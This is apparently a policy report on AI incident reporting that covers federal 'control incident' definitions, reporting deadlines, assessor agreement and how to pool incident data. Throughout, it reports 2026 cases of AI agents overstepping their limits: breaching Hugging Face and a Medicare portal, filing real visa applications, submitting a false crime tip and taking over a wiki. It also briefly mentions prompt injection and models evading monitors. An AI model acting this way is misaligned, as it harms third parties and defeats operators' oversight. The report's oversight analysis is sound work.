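A government that delegates drafting has to say what it is delegating. The simplest way is to name failure categories, the defined classes of event that companies will report. If Congress told a certified body to write rules for reporting the theft of model weights, an official could later check whether the rules covered every kind of theft. But if Congress used "loss of control" without defining it, the drafters would decide the scope of their own work, and the approving agency would have no definition to check their rules against.

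Categories that keep changing also make it hard to tell whether AI systems are becoming safer. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen et al., 2026) gives three reasons why a count of incidents might rise: the systems cause harm more often, more people use them, or people notice and report more of the harm. A new definition of an incident can also raise the count. California can separate some of these causes for self-driving cars, because companies that test them must report collisions and the state records the miles they drive. AI agents have no agreed measure of use equivalent to miles driven.

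There is not even agreement on what counts as one incident. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents in training or testing between July and October 2026, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* The article, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, puts the number at more than 80. Both counts could be right. Anthropic's 20 visa applications, for example, could be counted as one incident, two (one for each month in which they happened) or 20. Sidhu and colleagues list the choice of unit among the field's open problems.

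A category is stable enough to delegate if its wording stays the same long enough to compare reports from different years, and if different people applying it to the same facts usually reach the same answer. The newest federal category has had little time to pass either test.

### The October 2026 definitions

NIST, the NSA and CISA published their definitions on 16 October 2026. Their full name for the category is "SI control incident", because an executive order tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. A later administration could drop the term, so a reporting database should give each category a code that stays the same if the name changes.

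The National Law Review reproduces the definition, which has four parts:

- One or more AI agents took the action.
- The action was significant.
- The action was "uninstructed", meaning that neither the operator nor an adversary directed it.
- The action compromised explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures that the operator had imposed to define the task or ensure human oversight.

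The agencies' examples include moving physical equipment in unauthorised ways, contacting outsiders without permission, exploiting a weakness introduced by human error and making unauthorised financial transactions. The words "significant" and "implicit" leave the most room for judgement. An operator's implicit policies are unwritten, so an assessor has to work out what the operator would have forbidden if it had considered the action.

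A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. The category depends on how close the agent came to breaking a limit, which can differ from how close anyone came to harm. If an agent tries to send a form to a live government website and a network block stops it, that is probably a near miss, because the control held. If the form gets through, the event is not a near miss even if a clerk throws the form away, because the agent has already broken the limit.

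The exclusion of adversaries covers prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in material the agent reads, and models deliberately trained to misbehave. The agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed. There is good reason to separate these from uninstructed actions. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that ordinary security reporting assumes an attacker who exploits a weakness and an operator who suffers for it, so the form has fields for describing the attacker. When an agent goes beyond its task unprompted, there may be no attacker to describe, and the victim is often a third party. The remedies also differ, since a developer might respond to an attack by filtering what its agent reads, and to uninstructed behaviour by changing how it trains the model.

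TechRadar calls the exclusion a blind spot for the organisations that agents damage. If an agent deletes an organisation's records, the loss is the same whether or not a hacker told it to. The agencies would presumably answer that a hacker's involvement makes it a cybersecurity incident, for which other reporting channels exist. That is reasonable in voluntary guidance, but in a mandatory rule it could leave a gap, because CISA's compulsory cyber rule is not yet in force and will cover only critical infrastructure. A drafter who used the October definition as the only trigger for reporting AI incidents would be relying on a separate law to cover those involving hackers.

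The exclusion also makes the category depend on the cause, which a company may not know for weeks. An engineer who finds that an agent has been writing to strangers can see the messages at once, but has to read everything the agent read beforehand to find out whether a hidden instruction prompted them. An event could therefore be recorded as a control incident and later reclassified as an ordinary cyberattack, or the reverse.

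The document's reporting practices partly allow for this. Companies should notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including third parties that were not its final target, and meet their legal reporting duties. They can then voluntarily send details of control incidents and near misses to NIST and the NSA. The reports should concentrate on the unsanctioned actions and the explanation for them, which an assessor needs to apply the exclusion. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that companies should tell the public, where appropriate, "as early as feasible", which gives a drafter no deadline to copy.

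### Four events under four definitions

Four events from 2026 show how far the existing definitions disagree. All four happened while companies were training or testing models.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of the agents' hacking ability. OpenAI's August technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July.

An OpenAI agent got into the web portal of Medicare, Australia's public health-insurance scheme, which Services Australia runs. TechRadar lists the portal among the outside systems that agents reached without authorisation.

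Hoefer gives the usual account of the visa applications, in which Anthropic's model used the real State Department form because a practice version would not load. But according to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), Anthropic's report described the practice form without naming the agency, and the State Department released the visa figures separately. The two descriptions probably refer to the same episode.

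Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). On a page seeking information about an unsolved murder, the model submitted a false tip saying it had seen someone matching the description in the area. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives.

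The table treats all four definitions as if they had been in force and applied to the companies involved. The answers are judgements based on public accounts, except that Californian officials have said the Hugging Face attack did not meet their state's definition.

| Event | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | EU serious incident | Control incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | No: no death or injury | Probably, as loss of control | Possibly, if it seriously harmed property or breached European data-protection law | Yes |
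| Medicare portal | No: no known death or injury | Depends on the meaning of "loss of control" | Probably not | Yes, unless an adversary directed it |
| Visa applications | No: no death or injury | Depends on the meaning of "loss of control" | No: no serious harm | Probably |
| False tip | No: no death or injury | Doubtful, and the model may be too small | No: no serious harm | Arguable |

The answers are clearest under California's SB 53, which would not require a report for any of these incidents. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and public accounts do not suggest that any of these models deceived its developer in the way the fourth trigger requires.

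Under the FRONTIER Act, the answers depend on how an assessor reads "loss of control", which the U.S. House of Representatives text does not define. On a strict reading, a developer loses control when it tries to stop a model and cannot. Anthropic could have stopped both of its models, so neither the visas nor the tip would count. On a broad reading, a developer loses control when a model acts outside the limits set for it, and most of the four incidents would count. The Hugging Face breach is hard to exclude even on the strict reading, because OpenAI took a week to discover that its own agents were responsible and could not have stopped the attack before it knew.

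The EU definition depends on serious harm, but "harm" includes breaches of Union law that protects fundamental rights. If the agents at Hugging Face exposed Europeans' personal data, the breach might qualify on that ground. The Medicare case probably would not, since the records in question belong to Australians. The same intrusion into a French health portal might be reportable, although the agent would have behaved identically. (The EU's separate Code of Practice covers the Hugging Face breach more clearly.)

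The control-incident definition covers the most, because it depends on what the agent did, regardless of the result. The false tip is difficult to classify under it. According to Reporter.gr's *Μοντέλο της Anthropic εκτροχιάστηκε και υπέβαλε ψευδή πληροφορία για ανεξιχνίαστη δολοφονία*, Anthropic had told Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything with destructive consequences, but had not expressly told it not to submit forms. Two assessors could apply the definition honestly and disagree. One could say that the model did what it was asked, which was to carry out tasks on web pages. The other could say that any operator implicitly forbids lying to the police, and that contacting outsiders without permission is one of the agencies' own examples.

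"Significant" is also ambiguous for the visa applications. Nobody processed them, and Anthropic judged that its cases had minimal impact. If significance means impact, the applications might not count. They do count if it means the importance of the limit that the model crossed, because the barrier between a practice site and the real one makes testing safe.

Changing one fact at a time makes it easier to see what each definition depends on:

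| Change to the facts | Effect on the classification |
|---|---|
| Police act on the false tip and seriously injure someone | The EU definition probably applies. SB 53 applies if sending the tip was a loss of control of a frontier model. |
| Hidden text on a web page told the model to file the visa applications | They are no longer a control incident. SB 53 and the EU definition give the same answers as before. |
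| A network block stops the visa forms from leaving the test environment | They probably become a control near miss. |
| The model that sent the tip took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train | SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act cannot apply. The control-incident definition is unaffected. |

The training threshold may already matter in the real case, since Haiku is Anthropic's line of smaller models. A legislature may have good reasons to exempt small models from safety requirements, but a small model can send a false tip as easily as a large one.

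Drafters can use this exercise to test a definition before they write the standard. If officials think the government should have heard about all four events, a standard built on SB 53's definition cannot achieve that, however well drafters design the form. If officials want to hear only about the Hugging Face breach, the control-incident definition is too broad for a mandatory trigger and needs a severity threshold.

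### Where the clock starts

Reporting clocks produce the same kind of disagreement, even where everyone accepts that an event is reportable. The dates for the four events are:

| Event | Occurred | Developer detected it | Developer told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 21 July |
| Medicare portal | Day 0 | Unclear | Day 84 |
| Visa applications | May and August | Late September | 8 October |
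| False tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October |

TechRadar gives the 84-day figure for Australia. A White House statement in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* gives the late-September date for the visa applications, and PJ Media gives the date Anthropic contacted the State Department. HuffPost's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* puts the 19 applications made in August in 2026, as most accounts seem to, while PJ Media puts them in 2025. If 2025 is right, Anthropic took more than a year to notice them.

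The false tip has the most precise dates. It went undetected for 72 days, and Anthropic then took nine days to tell the police. Treating that notice as if it were the legally required report, the result under different clocks would be:

| Clock | Deadline | Notice on 7 October |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days from the event | 2 August | 66 days late |
| 72 hours from detection | 1 October | 6 days late |
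| 15 days from detection | 13 October | 6 days early |
| 72 hours from a formal determination, supposing the company made one on 5 October | 8 October | 1 day early |

The second and fourth rows have the same 72-hour limit but opposite results. A company that is slow to reach a formal view can meet a short deadline more easily than one that acts on its first suspicion. Starting the clock at the event avoids this, but it punishes companies for not reporting things they did not know about. The time since the event may still be a useful measure. Philadelphia's police complained about the two months it took to detect and report the tip, and most of that delay came before any detection-based clock would have started.

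The Hugging Face breach complicates matters because the victim knew first. According to Straight Arrow's *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*, Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July without naming OpenAI, and OpenAI confirmed five days later that the attack had come from its models. If the reporting period starts when the developer learns of an incident, a victim's public announcement does not start it. A drafter could require developers to check their logs within a set time whenever a plausible victim reports an unexplained intrusion.

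"Knowledge" is open to dispute. Members of Congress wrote to Anthropic about an earlier set of incidents, in which its models had breached outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. In a follow-up letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, they asked again whether anyone at Anthropic or its testing partner Irregular had seen anomalous activity, such as unexpected network traffic, before 23 July. If someone had, a reporting period that began at "reasonable belief" might have started then, depending on how suspicious the activity looked.

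Officials have to choose when the reporting deadline legally starts to run, since that determines who pays a fine. Drafters can make that choice easier to revise by requiring every report to include at least five dates: when the event began, when anyone first noticed a sign of it, when the company concluded that it was reportable, when it told those affected and when it told the government. An agency could then calculate how many reports would have been late under a different rule before adopting it.

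The same dates make comparisons over time more reliable. Databases often file AI incidents by report date. Abraham and colleagues examined 75 incidents involving self-driving vehicles and found a mean delay of 170 days between the event and the report. With such delays, a count by report date can show a surge months after the problem has ended. A count by event date avoids this, but recent months look safer than they were until the late reports arrive.

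### Measuring whether assessors agree

A drafter can test whether a category is clear by having two assessors sort the same reports independently. The share of reports on which they agree can be misleading, because two people who guess will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance alone.

The following example is hypothetical. Two assessors sort 100 reports. They agree that 20 are reportable and that 60 are not. They disagree about the other 20, and each of them considers 10 of those reportable:

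| | Assessor B: reportable | Assessor B: not reportable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor A: reportable | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Assessor A: not reportable | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 80 reports out of 100, so the observed agreement is 0.80. Each assessor calls 30% of the reports reportable. If they had picked those reports at random, both would have said "reportable" 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3) and "not reportable" 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), which makes an expected agreement of 0.58. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible beyond chance:

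κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 ≈ 0.52

By a common rule of thumb, that level of agreement is "moderate", but it is poor for a rule backed by fines. A company that followed Assessor A and one that followed Assessor B would each file 30 reports, but only 20 of those reports would be the same.

Simple agreement is even less informative when reportable events are rare, as they probably will be. If the assessors agree that 2 reports are reportable and 88 are not, and again split the remaining 10 evenly, agreement rises to 90% but kappa falls to about 0.23. They agree on only 2 of the 12 reports that at least one of them would have filed, so publishing only the 90% figure would make the definition look more reliable than it is.

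A sample of 100 reports is also fairly small. In the first example, the 95% confidence interval for kappa runs from roughly 0.34 to 0.71, or from weak to fairly strong agreement. About 400 reports would halve the width of that interval.

Measurements like this seem to be rare for AI incidents. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports and other accounts, offers several classification schemes on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Sidhu and colleagues say that nobody has applied any of the schemes to the whole database. Abraham and colleagues used about 1,200 of its incidents, which a language model had sorted into categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository. A single automated classifier can label a large collection with little effort, but its labels don't show whether two people would agree with each other or with the classifier.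 Abraham and colleagues also warn that different analysts might draw different boundaries between the study's own categories, which describe how far a type of incident has spread.

So a government has little evidence that any existing AI taxonomy is reliable enough to trigger a legal duty, and should ask for a test before approving one. The assessors should come from different organizations, such as a developer, an agency and a group that works with people harmed by AI, because three engineers from one company may agree for reasons unrelated to the definition. They should note which word caused each difficulty. Based on the four events, drafters could expect "significant", "implicit" and "loss of control" to come up often.

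Two further rounds of sorting would test what a single round cannot. In one, the assessors would sort each event twice, first using only what the company knew on the first day and then using the finished investigation. If many events changed category, the definition would depend too heavily on causes that emerge late, which is the main worry about excluding adversaries. In the other, the same people would sort the same reports six months later to check whether their understanding of the unchanged text had drifted.

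Some categories need more agreement than others. Sidhu and colleagues distinguish definitions, which create obligations and eventually have to be reconciled, from taxonomies, which answer different questions and can exist side by side. The reporting trigger should therefore pass a strict test, while labels that analysts add afterwards, such as the technical cause, can be less certain. One of the database's schemes already marks each label as "known" or "potential", and a reporting form could mark an adversary's involvement the same way.

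High agreement does not make a category a good one. Assessors would probably have agreed almost perfectly that none of the four events met SB 53's definition. Clear definitions are often narrow, because death and injury are easier to recognise than a breach of an implicit limit. A drafter who aimed only to maximise kappa would produce a clear standard that missed most of what happened in 2026. The approving agency therefore needs to see the agreement figures together with the list of excluded incidents proposed in the second section.

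### Leaving room for new failures

The strongest argument against settling categories now is that nobody knows what the next failures will look like. SB 53 became law in September 2025, and within about a year the incidents that most worried the federal government fell outside it. This was partly a policy choice, since California's legislators could have left out the injury requirement, but the idea of an agent moving from a practice website to a real one was hardly prominent when they wrote the law.

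Federal categories are still changing too. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that more than 400 participants at a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 discussed the need for consistent terms to classify them. The agency now plans to revise its main guide to incident response. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that one part would deal with cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and that a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. The October definition separates misuse, in which a person directs the system, from actions that nobody directed, but the second part would cover both. If a certified body wrote the October boundary into a binding rule this winter, NIST might move it before companies had to comply.

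Waiting also does harm, because companies are already sorting their incidents under private criteria, and every month without common categories adds more reports that nobody can compare. It would be better to fix a small core of categories now and leave the rest open.

The core categories should describe things that an outsider could recognise without knowing the cause or the technology. Four would cover a good deal:

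- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights.
- An agent acts on an outside system in a way its operator did not intend.
- A model disables, evades or deceives the people or software monitoring it.
- An AI system contributes to a death or serious injury.

All four 2026 events would fit the category for outside systems, including the false tip, which Anthropic described as unintended. A separate field on the form would record whether an adversary was involved, and companies could answer "unknown." After the investigation, the company would update that field without changing the event's category. An event could belong to more than one category, so a theft of weights that led to a death would count under both.

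Any other serious event would go under "other", with a written description. Companies might use this category to bury embarrassing events, so officials could require the drafters to review it at fixed intervals, and sooner if several similar events appeared in it. If three unrelated companies reported the same odd behaviour under "other", for example, that would be a good reason to create a new category. It is also unfair to fine a company for failing to report something that no rule described, so officials could limit penalties under "other" to events that passed a stated level of harm, or that the company knew about and concealed.

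Each revision of the categories should have a date and version number, and whoever files a report should state which version they used. If drafters split "acts on an outside system" into government and private systems, an analyst can add the two counts together and continue the old series. But if they move some events from that category into the one for evading monitoring, later counts in both categories can't be compared with earlier ones. Drafters should therefore prefer to split categories, and move a boundary only when it has clearly failed.

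When a category boundary has to move, someone can sort a sample of old reports under both versions and publish the difference. Before the United States switched to a new international classification of causes of death in 1999, the National Center for Health Statistics coded a large sample of deaths from 1996 under both the old and new systems, so that researchers could tell a real change in mortality from a change in the codes. Sorting a few hundred AI incident reports both ways would take two people perhaps a couple of weeks.

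Who can revise the categories should depend on whether the change is a policy decision or a technical one. A delegated body could add or split categories within "other" on its own and tell the government afterwards, because this would not create any new duty to report. Changing the core should require approval, because it would change what companies can be fined for not disclosing. NERC's experience suggests setting a deadline for that step, since its drafters have spent more than three years trying to define an attempted cyberattack.

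## Data that drafters can share

Drafters who revise the failure categories need to know how models have been failing, and one company's records cover only its own models. One odd event might be a fluke, but a second similar event suggests a pattern that may deserve its own category. That second event could easily happen at a different company.

### Why one company's records are not enough

A hypothetical example shows how much difference pooling makes. Suppose that agents at six developers occasionally post a secret access key on a public website. At each developer this happens at random, on average 0.5 times a year. For random events that average λ a year, the chance of at least two in one year is:

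P = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ)

For one developer, λ is 0.5, so P = 1 − 0.607 × 1.5 ≈ 0.09. For all six together, λ is 3, so P = 1 − 0.050 × 4 ≈ 0.80. One developer therefore has about a 9% chance of seeing the failure at least twice in a year, while someone who can read all six companies' records has about an 80% chance.

These figures assume that the failure is equally common at every developer, and that an event at one company has no bearing on events at the others. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly. The table changes one thing at a time:

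| Situation | Chance that one developer sees it twice | Chance that the pooled record shows it twice |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, independent rates | 9% | 80% |
| One developer averages 2.5 events a year and the other five average 0.1 each | 71% for the first, under 1% for each of the others | 80% |
| A shared cause makes all six fail at once, on average 0.5 times a year | 9% | 39% |
| Each developer fixes the problem for good after its first event | 0% | 76% |
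| Developers report only one event in five to the pool | 9% | 12% |

If some developers have more failures than others, the pooled figure doesn't change, because the total is still three events a year, but the developer with most of the failures can learn nearly as much from its own data as from the pool. If the failures have a shared cause, such as a flaw in a software tool that all six companies use, six simultaneous reports are no more useful than one for estimating how often the problem arises. They are much better evidence of the cause, though, because a developer looking only at its own logs might blame its own model.

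The fourth row may be closest to what happens with serious failures. A company that fixes its problems promptly never sees the same one twice, so only the pooled record can show a pattern. The last row is discouraging for voluntary schemes because, if companies report one event in five, the pool is barely more informative than one company's complete records.

Some failures might not look like failures in any single company's records. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) describes how pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market reacted to one another and pushed prices up, although nobody had arranged it. The paper criticizes the EU's draft guidance on serious incidents for assuming that one system causes each incident. A drafter working from one developer's reports would probably make the same assumption.

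### The OECD's common form

Incident reports can be pooled only if they record the same kinds of facts. In March 2025 the OECD published a common reporting form, which the drafters of ISO/IEC 25870 have since used as their starting point. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) chose the form's fields in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. They collected 88 candidates from four sources: the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, its portal of product recalls, its AI Incidents Monitor and the AI Incident Database. They kept the 10 that appeared in at least three of the four, then added 19 to fill gaps.

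Only seven of the 29 fields are compulsory:

- a title
- a description
- how the AI system relates to the incident
- who is submitting the report
- supporting material
- severity
- the type of harm.

The OECD's framework makes the date, the country, the developer's name, and the system's name and version optional. A report on the Hugging Face breach could satisfy it without giving the date or naming the company whose agents did it. This makes sense for a form that anyone can fill in, because a bystander may not know which model was involved, but a developer does know. Drafters can't learn much from comparing two reports if they can't tell whether both concern the same model. Perset and colleagues expect some users of the framework to make more fields compulsory. A standard for frontier developers should require at least the date and the system's name and version. The system's degree of autonomy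 and the steps that reproduce the failure, which are also optional, would be worth requiring too where the developer knows them.

The form can record near misses because its severity options include "hazard", which the OECD defines as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the OECD and the EU, like most policymakers, define an incident itself by harm that has already happened.

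The form is weaker on how much people use a system. Its closest field is a scale for breadth of deployment, from a pilot project to use across several sectors or countries, but calculating an incident rate requires a more exact measure. Santoro points out in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (2026) that the useful figure in hiring is the number of decisions that AI influenced, which employers don't have to disclose. Frontier developers could give whoever holds the record a monthly count of their agents' runs, separately from incident reports. Drafters could then check whether a company with many reports has worse models or just more activity.

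### What public databases miss

Public databases already pool incidents from many companies, but mostly incidents that journalists hear about. The OECD's monitor takes its entries from news outlets, at least until it opens to outside submissions. The two databases that Agarwal and Nene compared in May 2024, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, relied on volunteers and offered them no incentive. Four named people had submitted about half of the incidents in the AI Incident Database, and most of its leading sources were American or European news outlets. The United States accounted for 47% of AIAAIC's entries. AIAAIC also listed things that other databases might not count as incidents, such as scientific journals publishing papers with AI-written introductions.

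These databases are useful for studying public harm, but they miss much of what developers find in their own logs. According to ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*, the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database has recorded 30 incidents involving autonomous agents since 2022. OpenAI alone has disclosed 53 cases of agents uploading users' images to outside platforms. The database and OpenAI may count incidents differently, but a drafter who relied on the public record would probably think this failure is much rarer than it is.

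Abraham and colleagues suggest that governments support independent databases to cross-check what industry reports. The databases seem better suited to this than to serving as the drafters' main evidence. If a newspaper finds an incident that the developer never put in the confidential record, whoever holds the record can ask the developer why.

### How aviation pools its near misses

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an ambiguous approach procedure. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly survived. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to other airlines.

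The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting programme the following year. It soon concluded that pilots would not confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so it asked NASA to run the scheme. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has operated since 1976 and now receives around 100,000 reports a year. It works as follows:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or cabin-crew member sends NASA a report with their name and contact details on a detachable strip.
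2. Analysts read it and may telephone the reporter to ask for more information.
3. NASA returns the strip as proof of filing, and removes names and other identifying details from its records.
4. It warns the aviation authorities about urgent hazards and puts many of the anonymous reports in a public database.

People who file reports get some protection from penalties. If the Federal Aviation Administration learns of a violation in some other way, it will not fine the person or suspend their licence, provided they filed a report within ten days, the violation was inadvertent and they have had no other violation in the past five years. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The agency funds the system but does not learn who filed the reports.

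Copying this for AI faces two obstacles. First, NASA protects individuals, while the party with the most to lose from an AI report is usually a company. Perhaps the closest equivalent would be a channel for engineers at AI companies to describe a near miss without first getting approval from their employer's lawyers. Second, removing a name hides one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but it may not hide one frontier developer among six.

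NASA also warns that its reports cannot show how often something happens, because people choose whether to file them. A drafter can learn from the reports that a failure exists and how it unfolded, which is enough to propose a new category but not to set a threshold based on frequency.

### How American hospitals pool their errors

Congress created a different arrangement for healthcare in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. Hospitals and other providers voluntarily report errors and near misses to around 100 patient-safety organisations, most of them private, which analyse the reports and advise on prevention. The federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality lists each organisation for three years at a time, after the organisation certifies that it meets the legal requirements.

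In medicine, a federal agency writes the reporting form, called the Common Formats, with advice from outside experts, and private bodies collect the reports. This is the reverse of delegated drafting. It is some evidence that data fields don't need outside drafters. However, medicine changes more slowly than AI, and the agency could draw on decades of research into medical errors.

The law requires each patient-safety organisation to have contracts with at least two providers in every two-year period, so it has more than one source of reports. The law also excludes health insurers, and the government's rules exclude bodies that license or regulate providers. In return for reporting, hospitals get strong legal protection, because courts generally cannot order anyone to hand over the reports and analyses. Patients can still obtain the original medical records, and hospitals cannot use the law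 to hide information they have to keep for other reasons. In 2017, Florida's Supreme Court ruled that patients could see records of medical errors that state law required a hospital to keep, even though the hospital had sent them to such an organisation.

Pooling data across the organisations has been much slower. They can send anonymous data to a national network of databases, but the network published its first results only in 2019, fourteen years after the law passed. One reason seems to have been that many hospitals kept their records in other formats and had to convert them.

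| | Aviation | Patient safety |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the form | NASA | A federal health agency |
| Who collects reports | NASA | Around 100 listed organisations |
| Who reports | Individuals | Hospitals and other providers |
| Main protection | No penalty for many inadvertent violations | Courts generally cannot obtain the reports |
| Main weakness | Reports cannot show how often a failure occurs | Each organisation sees only part of the record |

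Frontier AI has too few developers for their reports to be split among many collectors. In the earlier example, if three developers reported to one body and three to another, each body would have only a 44% chance of seeing the failure twice in a year. The hospital model's legal protections would suit frontier AI better than its use of many collectors.

### Near misses and candid reports

No existing AI law creates anything like either system. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach, as GovAI notes, but the EU does not require developers to share such lessons routinely across the industry or require an independent investigation. Zaheed Kara's paper for GovAI, published on 18 September 2026, makes seven recommendations for closing gaps in the EU and state laws:

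- extend mandatory reporting to near misses
- cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
- make it easier to trace an agent's actions to whoever runs it
- specify which data developers must preserve
- try out safe harbours, which limit a company's legal exposure if it reports early and candidly
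- require developers to plan and carry out fixes, and share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

Several of these would directly improve the evidence that drafters see. An investigator can't reconstruct an event from deleted logs, and Hugging Face could not have named the source of its breach from the public record alone. The point about training and evaluation matters because most of the serious incidents that companies disclosed in 2026 happened during those stages.

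Near misses are the most contested item because the Frontier Model Forum (2026) would leave most of them to voluntary sharing. Its concern about trivial reports is reasonable if each near miss needs a full report within a few days. But the Forum's channel is hard to judge, since the Future of Life Institute (2025) found it unclear how the channel is used. Very few companies joined when the railways tried to copy NASA's voluntary scheme. The last row of the first table shows how a data pool is affected when most events are not reported to it.

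Developers could instead file short monthly lists of near misses, with a full report only when the holder asks for one. Bommasani and colleagues similarly advise California to require more supporting documents for more severe incidents. They also argue that such reporting can reveal new risks without regulators naming the harms in advance. Drafters would then not have to guess which near misses will matter.

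The recommendation on safe harbours is deliberately limited to pilot schemes. Abraham and colleagues similarly suggest giving companies that disclose near misses either liability protection or credit from regulators. Any such scheme would have to set a deadline for reporting. If a company could wait until a journalist called and then claim the protection, it would have little reason to report sooner. NASA's aviation scheme addresses this by giving aircraft pilots ten days to report. For AI, where months can pass before anyone notices an event, the period would have to run from the first sign of it, and the protection could lapse once an outsider had reported the same event.

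### Singapore's proposed pilot

A national record would still miss incidents abroad. On 28 October 2026, Singapore's Prime Minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed that interested countries start a small pilot for sharing reports of AI incidents. He was speaking to 22 countries and the European Commission at an online meeting hosted by the leaders of Finland and Norway. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*, the countries would first agree on common incident categories and the information to share, then work out how to collect and exchange it securely, and only then consider a wider framework. Participation could remain voluntary, and small groups of countries from different regions could develop the tools, according to CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot*.

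Wong also wanted reports from governments and businesses that use the models. Almost all current knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, but he said that users encounter serious failures and near misses too. The Hugging Face breach supports his point, because the victim knew about it first.

The pilot grew out of a September declaration that asked for, among other things, shared reporting of serious incidents. The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation* points out that the leaders of the United States and China did not sign it. Nearly all frontier developers are based in those two countries, so the pilot could begin with many reports from users and few logs from developers. The two countries have agreed on their own channel for AI incidents, but Delo's commentary *Kako bosta velesili krotili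 umetno inteligenco* argues that neither government yet gets the necessary information from its companies.

Many other countries would also have little to contribute at first. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using information up to the end of August and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Participants would also have to decide which incidents to pass on. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposed criteria for this in April, when no operational criteria existed.

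Wong's order of work is sensible because a few countries could test a common form on a few dozen cases within months, and their experience would be useful to the ISO committee before it finalizes its own text. Press accounts of the October meeting don't include a starting date, the participants or who would hold the data.

### What to keep confidential

Companies will disclose more in confidential records, but the public will be able to check less. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that fear of exposing intellectual property can lead to under-reporting. They suggest varying the level of detail by reader. Standard reports would have little free text and use categories broad enough for each to contain a fair number of reports. With six developers, many categories might hold one or two reports, and a competitor could guess whose they were. Whoever holds the reports would have to rely more on controlling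 who reads them than on removing names.

Drafters need more detail than the public does, because free text is often where a new kind of failure first shows up. One possible division is:

| Reader | What they see |
|---|---|
| Holder's analysts | Full reports, including the company's name |
| Drafters | Technical details and free text, without the company's name |
| Other developers | Warnings and lessons, without trade secrets |
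| People the incident affected | What happened to them, and whose system did it |
| The public | Named reports of serious incidents, and yearly figures and case summaries for near misses |

OpenAI's handling of its agents' takeover of a German wiki is a good argument against any secrecy. The company chose not to disclose the takeover, and people learned of it through Reuters. A confidential scheme might have let the company file a report, claim to have done its duty and still tell nobody else. Confidentiality should therefore not cover events that affected someone outside the company, except for details that would help an attacker or expose private data. It should never excuse a company from warning the victim.

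Incident reports need some protection from use as evidence, though less than most companies would like. ITWeb reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has subpoenaed OpenAI over incidents involving its models. If anything a developer told a safety body could become evidence in such an investigation, its lawyers would advise it to say little. But a company should not be able to shield evidence from courts by copying it into a report. Congress has already made this distinction for cyberattacks in CIRCIA, which bars courts from admitting a required report, or documents created solely to prepare it, but leaves the original logs available to them. CIRCIA also exempts the reports from freedom-of-information requests, and a federal body holding AI reports would need the same exemption.

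This protection doesn't have to weaken a duty to report. The EU's aviation rules combine mandatory and voluntary reporting with protection from punishment for the people who report, and Pustozerova and colleagues think a similar approach could work for the AI Act. A government could still fine a company for filing late or lying, while promising not to use an honest report against it.

### Who should hold the data

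The body that drafts the standard would find it convenient to keep the reports as well. In the electricity industry, NERC both writes the cyber-incident standard and runs the centre that receives the reports, so FERC depends largely on NERC's own studies and summaries to learn whether the standard works.

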